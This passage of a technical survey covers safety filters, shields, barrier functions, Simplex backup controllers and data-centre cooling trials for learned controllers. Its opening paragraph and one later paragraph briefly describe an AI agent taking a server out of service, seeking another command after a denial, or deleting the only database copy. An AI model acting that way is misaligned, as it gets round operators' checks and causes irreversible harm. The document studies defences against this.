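Blocking individual actions does not make a whole task safe, because the agent's earlier actions remain in effect. Suppose an agent takes one of a web shop's two servers out of service to install an older release, and the rule engine then denies the installation. The shop now runs on one server. If that server fails before someone returns the other to service, the shop goes down, even though the engine blocked every action its rules forbid.

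## Safety filters that correct a learned controller's actions

When a rule engine denies a command, an LLM agent can look for another command. In faster control loops, a safety filter has to send some action to the equipment at every step, because even keeping the old setting may be unsafe if a room is already heating up.

The controllers that these filters correct are mostly trained by *reinforcement learning*, which works by trial and error. The controller observes the state of the system, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that might be higher when the plant uses less energy. Training adjusts the controller's *policy*, the rule that maps states to actions, to increase the expected total reward. Engineers don't have to specify how the system works, but the controller may have to try a harmful action to learn that it is harmful. Engineers can create a soft constraint by subtracting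 from the reward when an action causes harm. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) note that a controller may ignore the constraint if the penalty is too small and become overcautious if it is too large.

### Shields

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) applied shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Each second, a learned controller sets the inlet valve to open or closed, trying to use as little energy as possible. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and users draw off between 0 and 1 litre per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

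The specification uses temporal logic, with **G** for "at every step" as before and **X** for "one step later":

**G** (level > 0) ∧ **G** (level < 100) ∧ **G** (open ∧ **X** closed → **XX** closed ∧ **XXX** closed)

A fourth condition, which mirrors the third, keeps a newly opened valve open. The shield is then built as follows:

1. A program turns the specification into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks how long ago the valve changed and enters an error state if a rule is broken. A second automaton describes how the water level can change. Together they have 602 states.
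2. The program treats these states as the board of a game. In each round, the environment picks any water level that the model allows, and the controller then picks a valve setting. The controller loses if the game ever reaches the error state.
3. The program finds the *winning region*, the set of states from which the controller can avoid losing forever. It starts with all the states except the error state and deletes every state from which the environment can force the game out of the set. Each deletion can expose further states, so the program repeats this step until nothing changes.
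4. While the controller runs, the shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to another state in the winning region.

If *W*ᵢ is the set after *i* rounds of deletion, the third step computes

*W*ᵢ₊₁ = {*g* ∈ *W*ᵢ : for every observation *l* there is an action *a* with δ(*g*, *l*, *a*) ∈ *W*ᵢ},

where δ gives the next state of the game. The set can only shrink and has finitely many members, so the process always ends.

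The resulting shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second with no outflow would raise the level from 93 litres to 99, or from 94 to 100. Once the valve has opened, the shield keeps it open until the level is at least 4 litres, since a tank that starts at 3 could be empty after three seconds with the valve closed. A rule that closed the valve at 99 litres would act too late, because the valve might have opened only a second earlier.

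Alshiekh and colleagues proved that a system with one of these shields never violates the specification, however the controller was trained, and that the shield blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in the model. Both proofs assume that the real system behaves as the model describes. If the tank does something the model excludes, such as leaking, the game counts as won and neither guarantee holds from then on.

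The shield can give the controller a list of permitted actions before it chooses, or replace the chosen action if it is unsafe. In the second arrangement, the controller can also rank several actions, and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one.

### Control barrier functions

Temperatures and power levels vary continuously, so a shield has to divide them into ranges. A control barrier function avoids this. It is a function *h* of the state *x* that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. If *x*′ is the next state, the filter requires

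*h*(*x*′) ≥ (1 − γ)*h*(*x*), with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

The distance to the limit may therefore shrink by at most a fraction γ in each step. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel, 2025) gives the short proof of safety. After *k* steps, *h* is at least (1 − γ)ᵏ times its starting value, so it cannot become negative if it started at zero or above.

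If many actions satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one nearest to the controller's proposal. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) explain in *Control Barrier Functions* that finding this action is usually a quadratic program, in which a solver minimises the squared size of the correction subject to linear constraints. With one constraint and no limits on the equipment, a formula gives the answer directly.

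Suppose a server room is at 26 °C and must not exceed 27 °C. Its temperature changes in each step by

*x*′ = *x* + 0.5(*q* − *u*),

where *q* is the heat from the servers, which is at most 3 units, and *u* is the cooling, which can be anything from 0 to 4 units. Let *h* = 27 − *x*, which is now 1, and let γ be 0.5. The controller proposes *u* = 1 to save energy. The filter does not know *q* in advance, so it assumes the maximum of 3. The distance to the limit may fall from 1 to 0.5 but no further, which means

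26 + 0.5(3 − *u*) ≤ 26.5, and therefore *u* ≥ 2.

The permitted action nearest to 1 is 2, so the filter doubles the cooling. If the controller keeps proposing too little and the heat stays at 3, the filter will require 2.5 units in the next step and 2.75 in the one after. The room approaches 27 °C but never exceeds it.

The outcome depends on how much heat the servers actually produce:

| Actual heat *q* | Next temperature with the proposed *u* = 1 | Next temperature with the corrected *u* = 2 |
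|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0 °C | 25.5 °C |
| 3 | 27.0 °C | 26.5 °C |
| 5 | 28.0 °C | 27.5 °C |

If *q* is 1, the correction wastes a unit of cooling, because the room would have stayed at 26 °C without it. If *q* is 5, the room still exceeds the limit, because the filter calculated the correction for a *q* of at most 3.

The middle row shows a less obvious drawback, which is that the filter can correct a safe action. The proposed action would have brought the room exactly to its limit, and 3 units of cooling could have held it there afterwards. The correction was therefore a false refusal, caused by the choice of γ. With γ = 1, the filter would have accepted the proposal, as an exact shield would have, whereas with γ = 0.1 it would have required 2.8 units. A small γ wastes more energy but leaves more room for error.

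Small errors in the model need not be serious. If the servers sometimes produce 3.5 units of heat, the filter's prediction is wrong by up to 0.25 °C per step. The temperature can then reach 27.5 °C but no higher, because the filter requires more cooling the further the room exceeds the limit. In general, if the prediction of *h* can be wrong by ε per step, the system stays where *h* ≥ −ε/γ. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) proves a bound of this form for controllers that rely on a simplified model. An operator who knows the likely error can lower the filter's limit by ε/γ to compensate.

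Choosing *h* is harder when the equipment responds slowly. Suppose the cooling is at 0 and can increase by only one unit per step. With 3 units of heat, the room warms by 1 °C in the next step and 0.5 °C in the one after, even if the cooling increases as fast as it can. A room at 26 °C will therefore exceed the 27 °C limit whatever the filter does. Ames and colleagues address this by defining *h* as the smallest distance to the limit that would occur if a fixed emergency manoeuvre began now. Here the manoeuvre is to increase the cooling at full speed, and *h* is 27 − *x* − 1.5, so the safe set includes only temperatures up to 25.5 °C while the cooling is off.

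### Projection and correction layers

Some controllers must choose hundreds of values that jointly satisfy a set of constraints. On a power grid, for example, the generators' total output must match demand, and no line may carry too much current. A solver can find such values but may be slow, so researchers train neural networks to imitate it. These networks are fast, but their answers often violate the constraints. A constraint layer is a final stage of the network that corrects those answers.

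Deep Constraint Completion and Correction (*DC3*; Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, 2021) works in two stages. Suppose two generators must together supply exactly 3 megawatts, and each can supply at most 2. In the completion stage, the neural network chooses only the first generator's output, say 2.6 megawatts, and the method calculates the second's from the required total, which gives 0.4. The total is correct, but the first generator exceeds its limit by 0.6 megawatts.

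The correction stage then takes gradient steps that reduce the squared overload while keeping the total at 3. With a step size of 0.25, each step halves the overload, so the first generator's output goes from 2.6 to 2.3, then to 2.15 and 2.075. After five steps, it still exceeds its limit of 2 by about 0.02. An engineer could have the correction stage aim for 1.9, and the output would then fall below 2 after three steps.

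DC3 therefore guarantees that the equations hold if the program can solve them for the missing values. Donti and colleagues' proof that the corrections converge covers only linear constraints, and in practice the method stops after a fixed number of steps. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) accordingly describes DC3 as satisfying constraints approximately. Donti and colleagues also tested DC3 on AC optimal power flow, the problem of finding the cheapest generator settings that obey the physics of the grid. They report near-optimal answers that respected the constraints, but their convergence proof does not cover this problem because its constraints are not linear.

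A projection layer instead moves the network's output to the nearest point that satisfies every constraint. In the example, it would change 2.6 and 0.4 directly to 2 and 1. *Pinet* (2025) does this for convex constraints, meaning that every point on a straight line between two permitted answers is also permitted. *CAffNet* (2026) handles linear constraints that change with the input, such as a line limit that depends on the weather. For nonlinear constraints, *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly approximates the constraints with linear ones and adjusts the output.

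| Method | Constraints | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty during training | Any | None |
| DC3 (Donti and colleagues) | Equations and inequalities, including nonlinear ones | Equations hold, inequalities hold approximately |
| *Pinet* | Convex | All hold |
| *CAffNet* | Linear, can depend on the input | All hold |
| HardNet++ (Goertzen and colleagues) | Linear and nonlinear | All hold to any chosen tolerance, under certain mathematical conditions |

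These guarantees cover the network's outputs, but that is not enough to keep the system safe over time. In the server room, a layer that enforces only 0 ≤ *u* ≤ 4 would accept *u* = 1 at 27 °C, and the next temperature could be 28 °C. The engineer has to add a constraint that links the action to the next state. If that constraint is the barrier condition *u* ≥ 3 − *h*, the projection layer makes the same corrections as the barrier filter.

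Su and colleagues identify the complicated, nonlinear relationship between an action and the next state as the main difficulty on power grids. A *safety layer* approximates this relationship with a linear function whose coefficients come from a trained neural network. This makes the correction quick to calculate, but a wrong coefficient can make an unsafe action look safe.

### Tests on antennas, job schedulers and power grids

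The best-documented network experiment controlled the tilt of base-station antennas. Tilting an antenna downwards strengthens the signal nearby and reduces interference with other cells, but too much tilt leaves some phones without coverage. In *Safe RAN control*, Nikou, Mujumdar and colleagues (2021) at Ericsson trained a controller that could tilt an antenna up or down by a fixed amount or leave it alone. The experiment used a simulated city with 7 base stations, 21 cells and 2,000 users.

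The researchers had no finite model of the network, so they estimated one from the controller's training records. They kept only the measurements used in the specification, sorted their values into a few ranges, and estimated how likely each action was to lead from one state to another. A program combined this model with the negated specification and searched for sequences of events that would violate the specification. The shield blocked any action with at least a 10% probability of leading to such a sequence.

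The shield raised the share of safe states from 76% to 81.6% under a specification about signal quality and coverage, and cut the number of unsafe states from 994 to 639 under another. But 18.4% of the states in the first test were still unsafe, so the shield did not enforce a hard constraint. Nikou and colleagues suggest blocking actions with any chance of a violation. Even then, the result would depend on an estimated model that leaves out most of the measurements.

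Total reward rose by 68.5% in the first test. Coverage and quality were part of both the reward and the specification, so enforcing the specification also pushed the controller towards higher reward. The test gives little evidence of how a shield affects reward when the reward and the specification conflict.

It is easy to write a formula that does not match the intended requirement. The English version of one specification requires that the antenna "never overshoots", meaning that its signal does not reach too far into other cells, but the formula requires only that at some point it does not overshoot. When a specification allowed no safe behaviour, the researchers relaxed it by trial and error. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation* (Aumayr, Feghhi and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier Ericsson design that needs no logical formula because its shield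 compares the learned controller's performance with that of safe baseline policies.

In data centres, Venkataswamy (2022) studied a scheduler called CoCoRL in *Job Scheduling in Datacenters using Constraint Controlled RL*. The simulated data centre had ten resources and ran partly on wind and solar power, so its capacity rose and fell with the weather. The scheduler earned a reward for the value of completed jobs and incurred a cost of 1 for each delayed job in each time step. Training maximised

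*J* − λ(*C* − *d*),

where *J* is the expected reward, *C* the expected cost, *d* the cost limit and λ the weight of the penalty. The weight adjusts automatically, rising when the cost exceeds the limit and falling when there is room to spare.

At 20% load, CoCoRL achieved 20% to 28% more job value than four simple rules, such as "shortest job first". At 100% to 120% load, when there was too much work for any scheduler, the advantage was 1% to 6%. With job records from a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory, the advantage was 11% to 23% at the lower load and 5% to 10% at the higher loads.

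According to a caption in the paper, this design keeps actions from violating constraints during training and deployment, but the design doesn't check individual actions. The limit also applies to an average. If *d* is 2,000, a run with a cost of 4,000 and a run with no delays together satisfy it. An average limit is reasonable for late jobs, because customers can tolerate a few of them, but it would be a poor way to protect a circuit breaker, because a single overload trips the breaker however low the average load has been.

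Su and colleagues found that the most common approach to constraints in power grid control is also an automatically adjusted penalty, which cannot guarantee that a limit holds. In one of their examples, the controller is penalized whenever a voltage deviates by more than 5% from its nominal value. By contrast, they classify projection, shields, safety layers and a method based on stability theory as able to enforce hard constraints. One study applied projection to several learned controllers of a local distribution grid and reported a safety rate of 100%. In another, a shield replaced actions that would have completely filled or emptied a battery.

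The review places barrier functions among the methods that only encourage safety, but that category covers methods that change the learning process. A barrier filter instead checks every action while the controller runs. This difference in use explains the apparent contradiction between the review and Ames and colleagues.

Almost all the grid results come from simulation. Su and colleagues found that tests on real equipment were rare and mostly involved low-risk tasks such as managing building energy use. They also warn that constraints that hold in theory may be violated on a real grid, because simulators are inaccurate and demand and renewable output are uncertain. A 100% safety rate in a simulator therefore shows mainly that the filter works when its model is accurate.

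### Filtering during training and in use

Engineers can apply a filter while the controller is learning, or only once it is in service. Filtering during training matters most when the controller learns on live equipment, where breaking a limit can do harm, rather than in a simulator.

A filter can also speed up learning because the controller spends less time on disastrous actions. In the water-tank test by Alshiekh and colleagues, controllers with and without a shield both found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. In a driving simulation, the shielded car never crashed, while the car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training.

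However, a controller protected by a filter may not learn which actions are dangerous. Suppose it proposes 1 unit of cooling and the filter applies 2. If training credits the good result to the proposal, the controller learns that proposing 1 works well. Training can penalize the proposal instead, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the final policy may still contain unsafe actions.

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, using a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Controllers performed better during training with a shield. But in most experiments, once the researchers removed the shield, they behaved less safely than controllers that had never had one. Punishing blocked actions did not solve the problem. The evidence comes from one game, but the mechanism is general, so a controller's safe record under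 a filter is not a good reason to switch the filter off.

If a filter is added only in service, the controller has not trained with its corrections and may keep proposing actions that the filter has to change. The system stays safe, but its behaviour may be far from what the training optimised. DC3 and HardNet++ avoid this by including the constraint layer in training, so that the network learns outputs that are still good after correction. DC3 can use a few correction steps during training and more in service, when accuracy matters more than speed. For a controller trained in a simulator, using the same filter in training and in service is probably the best default.

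### Where filters fail

The most severe limit on shields is the number of states. If each of the 21 antennas in the Ericsson simulation had 16 possible angles, there would be 16²¹ combinations, or about 2 × 10²⁵, before counting users or signal quality. Ericsson's controller avoids this by treating each cell separately, even though tilting one antenna affects its neighbours. Alshiekh and colleagues note that a shield needs to model only what matters for safety, and the water tank's shield leaves out energy use. But a coarse model has to allow for the worst case in everything it omits, so the shield refuses more safe actions.

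Könighofer and colleagues reduced the problem by examining, while the controller was running, only the states that the system could reach in the next few steps. This method does not guarantee an upper limit on computing time, so it suits systems that can wait for an answer, but not a radio scheduler that has to decide within 10 milliseconds. Their shield also tolerates a small probability of violation. When no model exists, a program can learn one from experience, as Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) showed for video games in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, though they acknowledge that this loses the strict guarantee.

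Filters also need accurate information about the current state. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that the original shields come from games with perfect information, in which the controller can observe everything that matters. Suppose the temperature reading in the server room is one step old and shows 26 °C, but the room has since warmed to 27 °C. The filter calculates from 26 °C and applies 2 units of cooling. The next temperature is 27.5 °C, even though the heat never exceeded 3.

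A filter that accounts for the delay can calculate the worst case. It starts from the old reading, adds the effect of the last action (1 unit of cooling against at most 3 of heat), and calculates that the room may already be at 27 °C. It then applies 3 units of cooling, which keeps the temperature within the limit. Paredes Salazar and colleagues tested a related idea on a simulated moving object whose controls responded one step late. The object stayed within its limits when the filter predicted further ahead than the delay. They also note that a filter checks the limit only at each measurement, so the system can briefly exceed it between measurements.

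The most serious failure is reaching a state with no safe action left. A shield with a correct model prevents this if the system starts in the winning region, because the shield has already ruled out every path to such a state. A filter that looks only a few steps ahead does not guarantee this. Goodall and Belardinelli give the example of a robot that can see two steps ahead. It avoids a nearby vat of acid but steps onto a conveyor belt that carries it into another one, and by the time it sees the second vat, it cannot escape.

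A filter can fail because the equipment is too weak, just as it can because of short foresight. Suppose the servers in the example can produce 5 units of heat indefinitely. At 26 °C, a filter that allows for this requires 4 units of cooling, the most the equipment can supply. The next temperature is 26.5 °C, where the filter would need 4.5 units. From then on, the room warms by half a degree per step even at full cooling, and no choice of *h* or γ can prevent it. *LEAP-CBF* (2026) addresses systems whose disturbances are unknown and may have no upper bound, but a filter can only choose actions that the equipment can carry out. To keep this room below 27 °C, the operator would have to install more cooling or let the filter control the heat too, for example by slowing down the servers.

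## Backup controllers and the cooling of data centres

A safety filter must work out a safe action for every situation. Operators can often get safe actions more simply from the older controller that ran the equipment before the learned one. In the Simplex architecture, such a trusted controller stays ready as a backup and takes over while it can still keep the system safe. Crenshaw (2008) credits the design to Lui Sha's 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*.

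### The Simplex architecture

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove the same for a fast, complicated one. They allow the fast program only to rearrange the items, so it cannot lose or change any. A checker then goes through the output once. If the output is out of order or late, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the final result is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

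A control command is harder to check than a sorted list, because nobody knows the one correct setting for a cooling plant. Simplex therefore checks where the command would lead. In each cycle:

1. The advanced controller, which may contain a neural network, proposes an action.
2. The switch predicts the state that this action would produce one step later.
3. If the backup controller could still keep the system safe from that state, the switch lets the action through, whether or not it is a good one.
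4. Otherwise, the switch discards the action and the backup controller acts.

The Boeing 777 airliner uses a similar arrangement. Its normal controller runs new, complex software, while its second controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years when Sha wrote. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the second controller can handle.

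Engineers have to verify only the backup controller and the switching logic, so they can retrain the advanced controller without repeating the proof. But the backup must be isolated from the advanced controller's faults, and it must run on time. If both controllers share a server and the advanced one uses up the memory, the backup may fail when the operator needs it.

### The recoverable set

A system can be within its limits and already beyond saving, like the 26 °C server room whose cooling could not increase fast enough. The switch therefore needs to know the *recoverable set*, which contains the states from which the backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define it as follows. Let *f*(*s*, *a*) be the state that follows when the controller takes action *a* in state *s*, let β(*s*) be the backup's action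 in that state, and let *U* be the set of unsafe states. The recoverable set *R* is the largest set that contains no state in *U* and satisfies

if *s* is in *R*, then *f*(*s*, β(*s*)) is in *R*.

The switching rule follows from this definition. If the advanced controller proposes *a* in state *s*, the backup takes over whenever *f*(*s*, *a*) is outside *R*. If the system is in *R*, the next state is also in *R*, either because the switch has checked the proposal and accepted it, or because the backup has taken over and keeps the system in *R* by definition. So if the predictions are correct, a system that starts in *R* never leaves it and never reaches *U*.

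In one test, Phan and colleagues used a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second. Its backup controller brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared, so stopping from speed *v* takes *v*²/(2 × 1.6) metres, or 20 centimetres at top speed. The rover must also stay 20 centimetres away from any obstacle, and the researchers allowed 1 centimetre for parts of an obstacle that stick out between two sensor beams. At top speed, the rover is therefore in a recoverable state if the nearest obstacle is at least 41 centimetres away.

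The controllers act every 0.1 seconds, and the rover covers 8 centimetres in that time at full speed. At 50 centimetres from an obstacle, the rover may continue at full speed, because it can still stop in time from 42 centimetres. At 42 centimetres, the backup controller brakes, and the rover stops 22 centimetres from the obstacle. If the backup controller braked one step late, the rover would stop at 14 centimetres and break the distance rule, and if it braked three steps late, the rover would hit the obstacle.

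Unlike a shield's winning region, the recoverable set includes only the states that one particular backup controller can handle. If a rover's backup controller could also steer around obstacles, the recoverable set would be larger and the backup would take over from the advanced controller less often, but engineers would have more to prove.

Braking distance has a simple formula, but in most systems the recoverable set is hard to calculate. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) note in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that methods for calculating such sets in advance generally do not scale to complex systems with many variables. An alternative is to simulate the backup controller from the predicted state until the system reaches a condition known to be safe, such as standing still. These simulations become less reliable the further ahead they run. Where even a one-step prediction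 is difficult, *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes shrinking the recoverable set by the furthest the state could move in one step, and switching to the backup controller as soon as the state leaves the smaller set.

### Giving control back

In early Simplex designs, the backup stayed in charge until a person re-enabled the advanced controller. This is safe, but the advanced controller's benefits are lost until then. If control returns as soon as the state is safe, the advanced controller may immediately propose the same action again. The two controllers then alternate, which can wear out equipment. In a cooling plant, the large refrigeration machines could repeatedly start and stop.

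Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex Architecture sets a stricter condition for returning control to the neural network than for letting it keep control. In their rover, the network regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 81 centimetres away, which is 41 centimetres plus the distance the rover travels in five steps at top speed. Their other method simulates the network for several steps and returns control to it if it would not trigger another switch to the backup controller in that time.

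*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) makes the handover gradual by applying a weighted average of the two controllers' actions. The average needs its own safety check, because the proof covers only the backup's action. For example, if one controller steers a vehicle left around an obstacle and the other steers it right, averaging their actions sends the vehicle straight into the obstacle.

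The neural network can also learn while the backup is in charge. It continues to propose actions, which the system does not carry out, and training penalizes those that would have taken the system out of the recoverable set. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs with the rover. Phan and colleagues then tested the network alone from 1,000 starting positions, ending a run whenever it proposed an unrecoverable action. About 71,000 training updates raised the number of runs that reached the target from 865 to 970 and cut the number with an unrecoverable action from 100 to 8, which is still enough to justify keeping the backup.

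How training treats rejected actions affects what a controller learns to propose. In a pendulum-balancing test, controllers trained on the backup's replacement actions proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while controllers trained on their own rejected actions, with a large penalty, did so in none. However, Könighofer and colleagues found that punishing blocked actions did not help in their Snake game.

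### Backups for cloud servers and video streams

Microsoft researchers applied similar safeguards to cloud servers in SOL, a framework they published in 2022. It supports small learning programs that manage a server's processor cores, power and memory. The developer of each program also writes functions that check the incoming data, test the model's accuracy and supply a default decision if the model fails the test. A separate loop carries out the decisions, so it can still act when the learning part stalls. It also monitors customers' programs and undoes any decision that harms them.

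Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020) studied a learned controller that chooses the picture quality of a video stream. The controller performed better than simple rules on networks that resembled its training data, but worse on unfamiliar ones. The researchers therefore had the video player switch to a simple rule, based on how much video it had stored, when the learned controller seemed uncertain. They tried three signs of uncertainty: measurements unlike those in training, disagreement among separately trained copies of the controller about the next action, and disagreement among copies of the part that predicts how well the stream will go.

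The backup rule here is exact, but the decision to use it is statistical. Copies trained on the same data can agree on a wrong answer. Suppose the learned controller would fail in 1% of sessions, and the trigger detects 95% of these failures but also reacts to 2% of normal sessions. In 10,000 sessions, it misses 5 of the 100 failures and interrupts 198 sessions that would have gone well. These error rates are acceptable for video, where a missed failure means a blurred or frozen picture, but not for a circuit breaker. SOL's accuracy tests have the same limitation, since they rely on a model's recent results.

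A controller can also stay close to a trusted one without ever handing over. In the method of Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, the learned policy's total cost after *h* steps, *J*ₕ, must satisfy

*J*ₕ ≤ (1 + λ)*J*ₕ† + *hb*,

where *J*ₕ† is the cost the trusted policy would have had, and λ and *b* set the allowance. This must hold at every step of every run, not just on average. The proof assumes that engineers know how sharply costs and states can change in response to an action, and that a disturbance has a limited effect under the trusted policy.

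Yang and colleagues suggest data-centre cooling as an application, but a limit on total cost still allows short periods of high cost, so a server room that has been cool all day could overheat in a few minutes. With λ = 0.1 and *b* = 0.5, if the trusted policy's total cost is 200 after 100 steps, the learned policy's limit is 270. If the learned policy's total were only 150 after 99 steps, the formula would allow it to add 120 in the next step.

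### Cooling in service

Cooling plants already have a controller that engineers trust, and it can serve as a backup for a learned controller. Google began in 2016 with neural networks that only made recommendations, and reported a 40% cut in cooling energy. This figure is now mainly of historical interest. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that later work criticised the result for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

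Gamble and Gao describe how, by 2018, the software was setting the plant's controls directly. It discarded any action whose effect it could not predict with confidence and checked the rest against limits set by Google's operators. The data centre's control system then checked the chosen action against its own limits. Operators could end autonomous control at any time, and the plant would return to its on-site rules.

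Two later projects published much more detail. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues adapted Google's method to a university campus and a building with shops, flats and a clinic (*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). Zhan, Zhu and colleagues worked in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China during 2024 (*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

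| | Google data centres (Gamble and Gao) | Two commercial sites (Luo and colleagues) | Two server rooms (Zhan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the limits | Google's operators | Building managers and the equipment supplier, Trane | The data centre, with advice from its engineers |
| How the limits worked | Checks in the cloud and on site | Exact checks on actions, predicted checks on results | Penalties in the training reward |
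| Energy saved | About 30% | 9% on the campus, 13% in the building | 14% to 21%, for the air-cooling units |
| Duration | Nine months of published results | Three months per site, on alternate days | 2,000 hours in total |
| Violations | Not reported | Some, about as often as with the old controller | None observed |

The savings are not directly comparable. Google measured its savings against the same plants' earlier performance. Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the learned controller and Trane's rules, left out the first two hours after each switch, and compared hours with similar weather and demand. Engineers had also improved Trane's rules before the test, so the 9% and 13% savings are probably conservative estimates.

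### How the two commercial sites were controlled

Every five minutes, the controller had to choose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. It generated about 100,000 combinations that satisfied all 59 constraints on these settings. Ten neural networks then predicted each combination's energy use and its effect on 24 measured quantities, such as the temperature of the chilled water.

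The controller added the spread of the ten predictions to their average before comparing the result with an upper limit. For instance, if the water must stay below 7.2 °C and the average prediction is 6.9 °C, an action passes with a spread of 0.2 °C but fails with a spread of 0.4 °C. The controller usually chose the action that passed with the best energy score, but 5% of the time it tried a promising action whose effect was less certain.

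The constraints on actions were hard because a program can check a proposed setting against a limit exactly. The limits on measured quantities held only if the neural networks predicted correctly. The building's own control system could also change an unsafe action before passing it to the equipment.

Control returned to Trane's rules automatically if the learned controller broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action. Google's team or Trane could also switch it off. Only Trane could then re-enable it, by hand, which prevented control from flipping back and forth. This fallback reacts after a violation, whereas a Simplex switch acts before one. Water slightly above its temperature limit does little harm in a shopping centre, but the same rule would act too late to protect equipment that fails at its limit.

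Writing the constraints took a long time. Building managers could tell whether a particular situation was acceptable but had never had to list every rule in advance. Some constraints conflicted, leaving the controller with no permitted action. Others prohibited actions already in use under Trane's own rules, and the engineers had to relax those constraints. In one case, the temperature limit applied to the main pipe, where the thermometer read about 1 °C lower than the chiller's. The learned controller compensated by setting the chiller about 1 °C above the limit. Applying that limit to the chiller's setting as a hard constraint would have caused a false refusal.

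### Offline learning in working server rooms

A controller that learns by trial and error could overheat live servers. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) gives this as the reason for training on a simulator. Zhan and colleagues used *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the controller learns from records of the existing controllers, without a simulator or live trials. Training discourages actions that differ greatly from the recorded ones.

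The controller set the fan speeds and water valves of up to 11 air-cooling units in each room. Its temperature limits were soft constraints in the training reward. As a stricter safeguard, the data centre's operator let the controller run only 4 units at first, then 6, and finally all of them, so conventional controllers still ran most of the units in the early tests. During a two-week test in one room, the cold aisles, from which the servers draw air, stayed below the 25 °C limit.

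The reported savings are in the electricity used by the air-cooling units relative to that used by the servers, and they leave out the plant that chills the water. The learned controller tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly more, which can shift some of the work to that plant. The largest reported saving, 21%, comes from comparing 24 hours in November with two daytime sessions in May. In that room, the units' consumption fell from 4.3–4.4% of the servers' electricity to 3.4%, so the saving was about 1% of what the servers used.

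The absence of violations is encouraging but not a guarantee. If every hour carried the same independent risk, 2,000 hours without a violation would be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with one violation every 670 hours, or about 13 a year. On a test system with 22 servers, two other learned controllers saved energy by letting the temperature exceed its limit. Zhan and colleagues' controller did not do this, even though its limits were also soft.

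Correcting a controller's actions appears to be safer than relying on the reward. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) cites a system that first imitated an existing controller and then had its actions corrected. It had far fewer temperature violations than a system that relied on the reward, and still saved substantial power. The review also finds that evidence from deployment is less developed than the algorithms.

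It is also unclear how much of the saving requires learning. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* points out that classical gradient-based optimisation, which is deterministic and suits the smooth physics of cooling, is "notably absent" from research on data-centre cooling. Most results from working plants compare a learned controller with hand-tuned rules, which other methods could probably improve on too.

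### Why a network is harder to hand back

Backup controllers suit cooling because temperatures usually change over minutes. Luo and colleagues' software had a minute to make each decision. A cooling plant also has relatively few settings, and its old controller can take over from most states that the learned one produces. If the learned controller wastes energy for an hour, the operator loses some money but no data.

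Networks have much less physical inertia than cooling systems. When a routing change overloads a link, packets can start to drop within milliseconds, long before a central controller begins its next five-minute cycle. The recoverable set, meaning the states from which a backup controller can restore safe operation, also changes with traffic and failures. Routes that were safe last week could overload another link if they are restored after demand has doubled or a cable has broken.

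A bad change can cut the connection that the backup controller needs to reach the routers, so part of the backup has to be in the routers themselves. Some routers can automatically restore their previous configuration if no engineer confirms the new one within a set time. This works like a Simplex switch triggered by a missing confirmation, although users may be without service until the time runs out.

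Belter and Głąbowski add that control of a telecom network is spread across many programs and domains, whose dependencies change as the network runs. A backup that is safe for the radio network may rely on capacity that another controller has just removed from the cloud.

Some actions in a cloud cannot be undone. If an agent deletes the only copy of a database, no backup controller can restore it. The switch has to block such a command before it runs, or the cloud provider has to delay the deletion, as Railway now does, so that the data can still be recovered.

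## Proving properties of the learned controller itself

Safety filters and backup controllers guard against mistakes while the learned component runs. Engineers can instead try to prove before deployment that a neural network never makes a specific mistake. Much of this work concerns congestion control, which decides how fast a sender transmits. Sending too fast fills queues in the network until packets are lost, and sending too slowly wastes capacity.

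### Exact search and interval bounds

A verification query consists of a trained network *N*, a condition *P* on its inputs and a condition *Q* that describes the unwanted output. The verifier searches for an input *x* that satisfies

*P*(*x*) ∧ *Q*(*N*(*x*)).

As in the verification of router configurations, a solution is a counterexample, and a proof that none exists covers every input in the range.

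Suppose a small network receives the queueing delay *d*, in tens of milliseconds, and the packet loss *l*, in per cent. Its output *y* is the change in the sending rate, in megabits per second. The hidden layer has two neurons, each of which calculates a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with zero:

- *h*₁ = max(0, *d* − *l*)
- *h*₂ = max(0, *d* + *l*)
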